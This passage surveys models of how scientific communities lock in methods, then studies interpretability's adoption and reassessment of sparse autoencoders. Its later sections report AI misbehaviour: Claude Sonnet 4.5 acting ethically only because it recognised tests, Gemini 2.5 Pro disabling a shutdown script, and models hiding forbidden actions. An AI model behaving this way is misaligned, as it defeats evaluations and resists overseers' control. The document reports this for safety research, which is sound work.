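Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, raising the new method's rate to 0.51 cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 0.525 the advantage disappeared, because both kinds of group nearly always found the better method.

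Group size had a similar effect. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent. But the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Few people would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that happens less than 1 percent of the time.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the methods are close in quality, the researchers are few, and each round produces little data. The two-team example fits this pattern because, although the methods differ by ten percentage points, five trials are too few to show the difference reliably. If each team ran 50 trials, both would drop the better method about 0.3 percent of the time when working separately and about 1.7 percent of the time when pooling their results, so separation would help little.

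Zollman had written that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse in his model, so a difference too small to detect may remain. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try a method they think is worse. When they did this often enough, the ranking reversed and the fully connected group did better. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that we should be less confident that the effect is common in real science, since nobody knows which model or settings a given field resembles. They also cited two experiments that provide some support for the effect. In one, people searched for high-paying spots among many possibilities, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult.

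A young subfield may meet the conditions more often than a mature one, because it has few teams and its experiments may be small or hard to score. Interpretability researchers, for example, have no agreed measure of a good explanation, so they could take a long time to notice that one method is slightly better than another. But they can repeat many experiments on open models in an afternoon, which makes misleading results from bad luck much easier to correct.

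### The ulcer story

Zollman later illustrated the model with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American specialist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. He had used a staining method that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. In the usual account, his result led doctors to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrate on stomach acid for about 30 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the major cause, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

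Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much support the bacterial hypothesis had before Palmer's study. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other possibilities. The string "acid" appeared in 145. Most researchers had already dropped the bacterial hypothesis, so Palmer's study can hardly have been what ended it. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress.

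The search covered only English-language papers from one decade, so it can't show when or why the bacterial theory declined. But it removes the best-known example of the effect, and Radomski and colleagues think a replacement will be hard to find. They point out that when a result spreads widely, more people are in a position to notice what is wrong with it, and that scientists who hear an unwelcome result usually start an argument instead of all giving up at once. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model can't do either, because they accept every result at face value.

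The model is still useful for finding a possible drawback of sharing that most people would not have thought of. But it is a poor reason to tell scientists to communicate less, particularly when there are other ways to keep people working on a promising method.

### Other ways to keep options open

Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to restrict the flow of data just when data are scarce. They would rather researchers keep testing both methods or demand more evidence before rejecting one. In the two-team example, teams that pooled their results and had to complete 40 trials before deciding would drop the better method about 7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for separate teams after ten trials between them. The extra 30 trials would take time and money, but both teams would benefit from them.

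Zollman later found that stubborn researchers can have the same effect, because a person with strong initial beliefs keeps testing a method after a few bad results. In these models the benefit comes from disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. If researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question.

The way researchers copy each other also affects which method a community settles on. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copy a random solution from those better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one. If everyone copies the current best solution, the group stops exploring others that might have led somewhere better. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2019), researchers also like to do what their neighbours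 do. This generally makes the community less likely to agree on the truth, and disagreement can become permanent.

Philip Kitcher had earlier asked, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), whether ambition could spread researchers across methods. In his main example, a community of chemists is trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist who cares only about the truth uses them. But only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, so the chemists are "still working on the problem".

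Suppose 30 chemists are competing for a prize for the first solution. X-rays have a 60 percent chance of working and model-building has a 30 percent chance, as long as a few people try each. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work, and that everybody using it is equally likely to win the prize. If all 30 use X-rays, each has a 2 percent chance of winning. The less crowded method then offers better odds, so chemists switch to it until 20 use X-rays and 10 build models. Each chemist now has a 3 percent chance, since 60/20 and 30/10 are both 3, and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success has risen from 60 to 90 percent, even though each chemist was only trying to win the prize.

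This works less well if a method needs many people to have any real chance. If model-building needs five, a chemist who switches from X-rays by himself will almost certainly win nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher found that large communities can get stuck this way. His remedy was to let whole laboratories switch together. A director who moves five people to model-building gives each of them a 6 percent chance of the prize instead of 2 percent. Kitcher therefore saw some benefit in directors who can decide what their students work on.

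Kitcher admitted that the model idealises by assuming that chemists know each method's chances of success, when in practice people disagree about them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes another approach, in which methods are points on a landscape and researchers learn how good each one is only by exploring. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions also help distribute researchers, and that moving them between methods is difficult in practice. A chemist trained on X-rays may need years to become good at another method, so a community that wants to keep several methods available has to train people in more than one.

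Arthur and Kitcher reach opposite conclusions mainly because Arthur assumes that each new user makes a method more attractive to the next person, while Kitcher assumes that each new user reduces everybody else's chance of the prize. A research community can resemble either model, depending on what it rewards. When American cancer researchers took up oncogenes, newcomers could get grants and papers for adding small pieces to a popular topic, so the crowd did not put them off. More of them might have chosen a different topic if only the first team to solve a problem had received credit. A funder could encourage researchers to spread across methods, as in Kitcher's model, by reserving some grants for less popular methods and making those grants large enough for a whole team.

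### Large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested whether fields become stuck on established work as they grow. They analysed 1.8 billion citations and 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on the ones they already know. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to spread gradually.

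One of their measures is the correlation between the rankings of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order did not change. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

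New papers were also less likely to displace old ones in larger subjects. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. By this measure, about 49 percent of papers were disruptive in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 percent in those with 100,000. Papers from 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent took a median of about nine years to do so in a small subject and less than a year in a very large one. A paper in a large subject may therefore never attract attention if it doesn't do so immediately.

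These results are consistent with increasing returns, but they do not show that anyone chose the wrong method. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way to measure small amounts of protein, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that the field has progressed in that time. Researchers can cite the same tool for decades while their views about what they study with it change.

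In the supplement to their article, Chu and Evans consider whether cause and effect could also run the other way, with young fields exploring until they find a fruitful set of ideas, which then helps them grow. Size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule this explanation out. They also found that experienced researchers cited the best-known papers more as their fields grew, so the pattern does not come only from newcomers who were taught a fixed reading list.

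Mechanistic interpretability is tiny by these standards, but machine learning as a whole is much larger. If Chu and Evans are right, interpretability researchers may find it easier to change direction among themselves than to get other machine learning researchers to notice.

### After a star dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found a way to study what happens when a field loses its leading figure. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. For each one, the researchers used a program that groups papers by content to find the small fields in which the scientist had recently published. They then compared these with similar fields whose stars were still alive. The effect of a death is

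(change in the star's fields) − (change in the comparison fields)

so a general rise in publishing does not count. If outsiders' papers rose by 12 percent in the first group and 3 percent in the second, for instance, the death would account for 9 points.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published more, by 8.6 percent on average according to an earlier version of the article. Most of these new contributors came from other fields and were not the star's rivals. They drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

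Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's field. Stars do not seem to have kept them out by using influence over grants or journals. Most of the newcomers entered fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. Outsiders also seem to have avoided fields with tight-knit groups of co-authors or a narrow set of techniques. The close groups that Mullins thought could start a specialty may therefore make it harder to change later.

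This is better evidence than case histories, because the date of a death usually has little to do with how promising a field's methods are. It shows that a leader can affect who enters a field without blocking anyone. It doesn't show that the star's approach was wrong, since a paper can be highly cited because it opens up a fashionable topic. Even a correct approach may leave room for new ones after its main champion dies.

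The finding makes the charge that researchers defer to Chris Olah more plausible in one respect, because people may avoid challenging a leading figure even if nobody discourages them. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where researchers organise their work differently. Most of the scientists they studied worked in small, partly independent university groups, whereas much of interpretability research takes place in a few companies, where a new manager can redirect a team while the field's leading figures are still alive.

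## Sparse autoencoders: how interpretability took up a method and then questioned it

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, a method it had spent much of 2024 developing. Anthropic, OpenAI and many academics had also invested heavily in it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Researchers took up the method and then reassessed it within about three years, and many of the people involved explained their decisions in public, so it is a good case for checking whether a community committed to a method too early.

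### Why single neurons were not enough

Some of the neurons, or single units, that Chris Olah studied in image networks had a clear role, such as detecting wheels. Others responded to unrelated things, including one that became active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make safety work harder because someone who finds this one active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and switching it off may damage the network's ability to detect either.

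A possible explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept would have its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and the directions would overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can do this. Their simplest network had to squeeze five inputs through two numbers and recover all five. When the inputs were always active, the trained network kept only the two most important. When each was active only 10 percent of the time, it kept all five, with directions that pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

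Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active input also produces a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, for each of its neighbours. For the other two inputs the false reading is cos 144°, or −0.81. The network turns negative readings into zeros, and it can remove the 0.31 by subtracting a small constant from every reading. Errors therefore arise mostly when two inputs are active together, which is rare. The chance that at most one of the five is active is

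0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.92

If each input were active half the time, the chance would be only 0.19. Most concepts are also rare in ordinary text. Few sentences mention DNA or the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. Large language models could plausibly use the same trick, though a toy network can't prove they do.

### Learning a dictionary

If superposition is right, researchers should be able to separate the concepts by finding their directions. Let x be the model's activations at one point, a list of n numbers. A sparse autoencoder first calculates a strength for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than n:

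fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and training sets the values of w, b, c and d. The aim of the training is to make this sum as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could keep the penalty small by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

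An autoencoder learns features without a preset list of concepts. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents. The method can therefore find a concept that nobody had thought of, but there are no known correct answers to check the result against.

The idea came from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used sparse coding on natural images in 1996. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues tried it on toy data in late 2022. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied it to small language models, and in October Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

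Larger projects followed in 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science, and DeepMind released its Gemma Scope collection. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when it turned the feature up, the model claimed to be the bridge.

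### Two numbers for every paper

Researchers compared autoencoders on two measures. One was the average number of features active at a time, where fewer is better. The other was how well the reconstruction could stand in for the real activations, which they often expressed as the share of the model's performance recovered:

(error with zeros − error with reconstruction) / (error with zeros − original error)

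"Error" here is the model's average error in predicting the next word, and "with zeros" means that the researcher has set the activations to zero. Researchers could plot one measure against the other, and a new design counted as an improvement if its curve lay above the old ones.

The first designs had an obvious flaw, which researchers call shrinkage. The sparsity penalty made the estimate of every feature's strength too low. Suppose one feature explains the activations completely and its true strength is a. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's estimate of that strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so if a is 3 and λ is 1, the estimate is 2.5. To fix this, OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest features. DeepMind's JumpReLU design ignored strengths below a learned threshold and penalised the number of active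 features instead of their size. Several other teams published fixes within a few months.

This work was productive, as research on adversarial examples had been, because everyone agreed on what counted as better. A student could change one part of the design, train it on a public model and compare it with published results, and a referee could judge the plot without a theory of what features are. But nobody knew how good a score had to be. Suppose a hypothetical model's average error is 2.5, and it rises to 12.5 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.6 when they are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 99 percent of the performance, but even small increases in this kind of error can matter a lot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's real activations with its autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with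 a tenth of the computing power.

Optimising for sparsity can also produce a misleading dictionary. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the "snake" feature also encodes the first letter and the S feature stays inactive. The S feature then seems reliable but misses "snake". David Chanin and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption" in 2024. It is worse for safety researchers than ordinary noise, because a feature that seems to detect deception could have similar exceptions that nobody has noticed.

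### DeepMind's test

Over the following months, the DeepMind team tried using sparse autoencoders for a task that other people cared about, detecting users who ask a model for something harmful, including those who disguise the request. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, it should already make something possible that was hard without it.

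The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier that language researchers had used for years, can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter chat model. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around safety training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless uses of alarming text that were not in the training data. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless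 one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe could use | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Failed to fit even the training data | Below the ordinary probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
| The autoencoder's whole reconstruction | 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.048 below the ordinary probe |

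The result was the opposite of the prediction. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row shows that part of the problem was the reconstruction, which had lost information the probe needed on unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its training data. When the team looked at which features best separated the two sets of training prompts, one feature seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by classifying questions as harmless. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoders' contribution.

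Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had just reached a similar conclusion across many more datasets. They tested SAEs where an advantage seemed most likely, such as when examples are scarce, labels are wrong or one class is rare, and found no consistent one. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks, since newer designs had improved reconstruction without reliably improving that performance. They added that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare with, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". The two studies were not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind co-authored both. But other groups also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

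Bricken and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and Engels showed that a better ordinary probe could usually match that technique.

Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful but unlikely to be a game-changer, and speculated that the field was "over-invested in them". They said that the probing results alone would not have justified a change of course. They gave more weight to how hard it was to find good uses after so much work.

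### Was it a fair test?

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the experiment did not measure what DeepMind said it did. Even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because there is no strong reason to expect a classifier to generalise better just because it uses few concepts. If so, the result weakened a particular hope about interpretability but was little evidence of whether autoencoders find the right features. Another reader pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when there is clean labelled data, and that a model's own concept might be "schmarmful", meaning almost but not quite what people call harmful. A faithful autoencoder would find the model's concept and score lower as a result.

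DeepMind's researchers replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing a safety team needs to detect. They could have accepted a result slightly below the probe's, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had missed the right concept or that the model had no such concept, and either would limit the method's usefulness. This reply is convincing as guidance on what a team should work on over the next year, but a classification test can't settle whether the dictionary is accurate, and on that question Marks's objection is stronger.

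Marks also proposed a better kind of task. Suppose a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and nobody has data that separates the two. A probe can't be trained on such data to isolate gender, but a person who can read the features could recognise and remove the ones for gender. Marks and colleagues had done this in 2024. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This made the demonstration less impressive, but the argument would still hold for concepts not tied to particular words.

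### Proxy tasks

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team extended its criticism from one method to how the field works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals researchers can't yet test directly. Joshua Engels, who had worked on the probing study at MIT, was one of Nanda's coauthors on the paper.

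The team judged that it had made "significant tactical errors" with sparse autoencoders, and that it would have progressed much faster if it had scored its work on proxy tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether the method would provide a readable account of any activation. It knew that new designs lowered reconstruction error, but could not tell from this what the autoencoders could do. Nobody can check how much time proxy tasks would have saved, but the team's judgement is more credible than most claims about work that was never done, because the team was criticising its own record.

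The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know what it would do if it did not recognise them.

They used a steering vector, which can be as simple as the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. If a₁ comes from a prompt about being tested and a₂ from one about ordinary use, then

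v = a₁ − a₂

and the researcher replaces each activation x with x − kv, where k sets the strength. With the awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had hoped that years of work on them would produce cleaner directions.

The model's rate of misbehavior in real use may differ from 8 percent. Subtracting a vector can have side effects, and several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests did not make it misbehave. But the experiment did show that the earlier result of zero was unreliable.

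DeepMind concludes that researchers should try the simplest method first. Its team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the project without examining its internals.

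A proxy task can mislead too. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without writing one. The team recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. Researchers would have benefited from asking the same question about the two old measures, so the change to proxy tasks will help only if they keep asking it.

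Lindsey's team, which had done the work DeepMind admired, is wary of choosing a task too early and prefers to explore an odd behaviour freely and use an objective test at the end. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two, until the researchers found a direction that seemed to correspond to the model's usual persona. DeepMind accepts that this works for people with good judgement and early access to new models, but advises most others to stop after about two weeks if they have found nothing they can test.

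### Does the field have a paradigm?

Interpretability researchers often describe their subfield as pre-paradigmatic. Lee Sharkey disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the subfield inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. Neuroscientists already thought of concepts as patterns across many neurons and tested a neuron's role by disabling it.

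Within that paradigm Sharkey sees two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, simply showing that a network contained structure people could understand counted as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had been describing neurons with mixed roles since perhaps 1998. *Toy Models of Superposition* and sparse autoencoders started the second wave, which had its own unsolved anomalies by 2025. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, small dictionaries missed some features, and larger ones split features into ever narrower pieces. In Sharkey's view, DeepMind's negative results tipped the field into a second crisis.

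Sharkey suggests that a third wave could come from his team's work on splitting a network's weights into parts. Because the parts must add up to the original weights, the method can't leave anything out or divide concepts without limit. Sharkey helped introduce sparse autoencoders to interpretability and now works on this alternative, so he has a stake in this account. He says the newer methods are not yet scalable or robust enough. He also concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call the field pre-paradigmatic.

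Another interpretability researcher had argued in 2024 that the field lacked good paradigms, and scored three candidates on a scale up to five. A mathematical description of how transformers combine their parts did best, with 4.5 for evidence and 5 for generality, but, like a list of all the chemicals in an animal, it was too detailed to answer the questions people care about. Superposition got 3 for evidence, because polysemantic neurons have other possible explanations and readable features do not prove that an autoencoder has found what the model uses. The researcher borrowed an example from Jake Mendel about a model that tracks only animals' leg length and tail length. If the data included just three kinds of animal, an autoencoder would probably find one easily named feature per animal instead of the two lengths the model uses.

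The two views are closer than they seem. On both, researchers share habits and tools, and the central concept, the feature, is poorly defined. Kuhn's terms fit the events of 2025 only partly. He thought that scientists abandon a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, but DeepMind moved on without a new theory of what is inside a network. Researchers can use proxy tasks to choose and check their projects, but these tasks don't explain anything about superposition.

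### Whether to aim for full understanding

Some critics think the original aim was a mistake. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that large AI models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to a set of mechanisms small enough for a person to follow. They listed methods from the previous decade that had raised similar hopes and then disappointed people. They recommended starting from broad patterns in a model's activity and working downwards, and Hendrycks had helped develop methods of this kind.

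Steering Sonnet 4.5 took only a crude direction, which supports their positive advice but not the claim that detailed work is useless. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that a similar objection would rule out cell biology because cells are tiny and bodies are large, even though many cancer treatments depend on it. He still thought that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He had once seen a low chance that the field would achieve something enormous, but now saw a high chance that it would be moderately useful.

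Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious version of interpretability in December 2025. He argued that an explanation of how a network works is more likely to hold for future models than a technique that happens to succeed on present ones. He also argued that such work does get feedback, because a researcher can remove everything outside the proposed mechanism and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao's team had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and the mechanisms it found in them were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. Such models need far more computing power to train. DeepMind's team sees no sign that methods of this type will become efficient enough for the most capable models, though it says ambitious work should continue as one bet among several.

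In 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that proxy tasks would crowd out understanding. The critic argued that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet under the new standard the result has to beat methods that don't look inside. The critic predicted that only projects that raise a score will survive, and that people will eventually stop asking separately whether those projects taught anyone how the model works. The critic would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding or to results.

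DeepMind had partly anticipated this. Its proxy tasks include finding a hidden goal in a deliberately altered model and using an explanation to make a surprising prediction that turns out to be right. Those tasks reward understanding, but they are harder to set up and score than a contest between detectors, and in 2024 researchers under pressure to publish drifted towards work that was easy to score. The critic's worry is therefore a reasonable forecast, though the critic overlooks part of DeepMind's proposal.

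### Anthropic's work in 2026

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders while it built alternatives. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but noted that even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, and that many concern grammar or particular words. To address this, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the usual features were about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77 percent of the time. But they were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74 percent correct against 95 percent for the usual features.

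In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a more radical replacement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method still aims for low reconstruction error, but it replaces the list of features with a passage of English. In auditing tests, it revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without saying so, and it helped AI agents work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Its main weakness is that the description can include things that are not in the activation, so they checked their findings with other methods.

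The team has also developed the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts represented at a point in the middle of a model by estimating how a small change there would affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest estimates and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November, went back to single neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron active. Shone and Dunlap also studied the fixed vector that an active neuron adds to the model's running calculation, and reported that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. In open-weight models, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.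 They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and needed no training of their own. If these results hold for the largest models, the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve was smaller than most people thought.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved in much the same direction as DeepMind's. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at several levels of detail.

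Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what models now do. They solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what a model was thinking when it did so. A team could accept these reasons and still believe that full decomposition would have succeeded eventually. DeepMind's experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the old programme than Lindsey's update, which better shows how urgent the new work has become.

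### Lock-in or correction?

Researchers seem to have locked in their way of scoring sparse autoencoders too early. For more than a year, many competed to improve reconstruction and sparsity before anyone had shown that better scores led to better tools. The strongest alternatives, such as probes, were old and needed little compute. In the discussion where Marks replied to DeepMind, another researcher recalled finding in 2023 that the difference between two average activations worked very well for steering and classification. The result appeared as one figure in a long paper, and nobody compared the method with sparse autoencoders at the time.

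The field's commitment to the method was looser. DeepMind, which had helped develop sparse autoencoders, published its negative results on them 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the criticism came from within the field rather than from a rival field or a new generation. The critics did not suffer for it, since Engels went on to join DeepMind's team and Kantamneni went to Anthropic. Anthropic also kept using the autoencoders for the exploratory work they are good at, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model all abandon a promising idea after some bad luck. This evidence suggests that the field briefly locked in on one way of measuring success and then corrected itself quickly by the standards of most sciences.

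Some of this speed may have come from having a few large teams whose leaders could change direction at once. The same leaders had helped make the method popular, so their influence has drawbacks as well as benefits. What smaller groups did after March 2025 could help show whether people followed the evidence or the leaders. If they were weighing the evidence, they should have dropped sparse autoencoders for classification, where the results were poor, and kept them for finding unexpected features, where the results were better. If they simply stopped using them, they were more likely deferring to the leaders. Somebody could check this by sorting papers from before and after that date by task and by whether they compare sparse autoencoders with a simple method.

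Rerunning DeepMind's test with only the models and autoencoders that existed at the end of 2023 would also help show how much lock-in harmed the field. If ordinary probes already won easily, a few weeks of work could have warned researchers before the field's busiest year, and the harm was substantial. If the results were close, the surge of 2024 looks more like a sensible gamble. If the work on neurons succeeds on the most capable models, researchers will also have spent about three years neglecting a less resource-intensive option because nearly everyone accepted the same description of the problem.

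The two best-known company teams now both favour work that is likely to be useful soon, which leaves slower projects to people such as Gao and Sharkey. Nanda also told Wiblin that interpretability probably attracts too many newcomers compared with other safety research, partly because its puzzles are appealing and its teaching materials are better. These are the increasing returns that Arthur described, and a change of method inside the subfield does not reduce them. The new way of judging methods at least allows a direct check, because researchers could rank several methods on a proxy task today and see whether the ranking is the same for the next generation of models.
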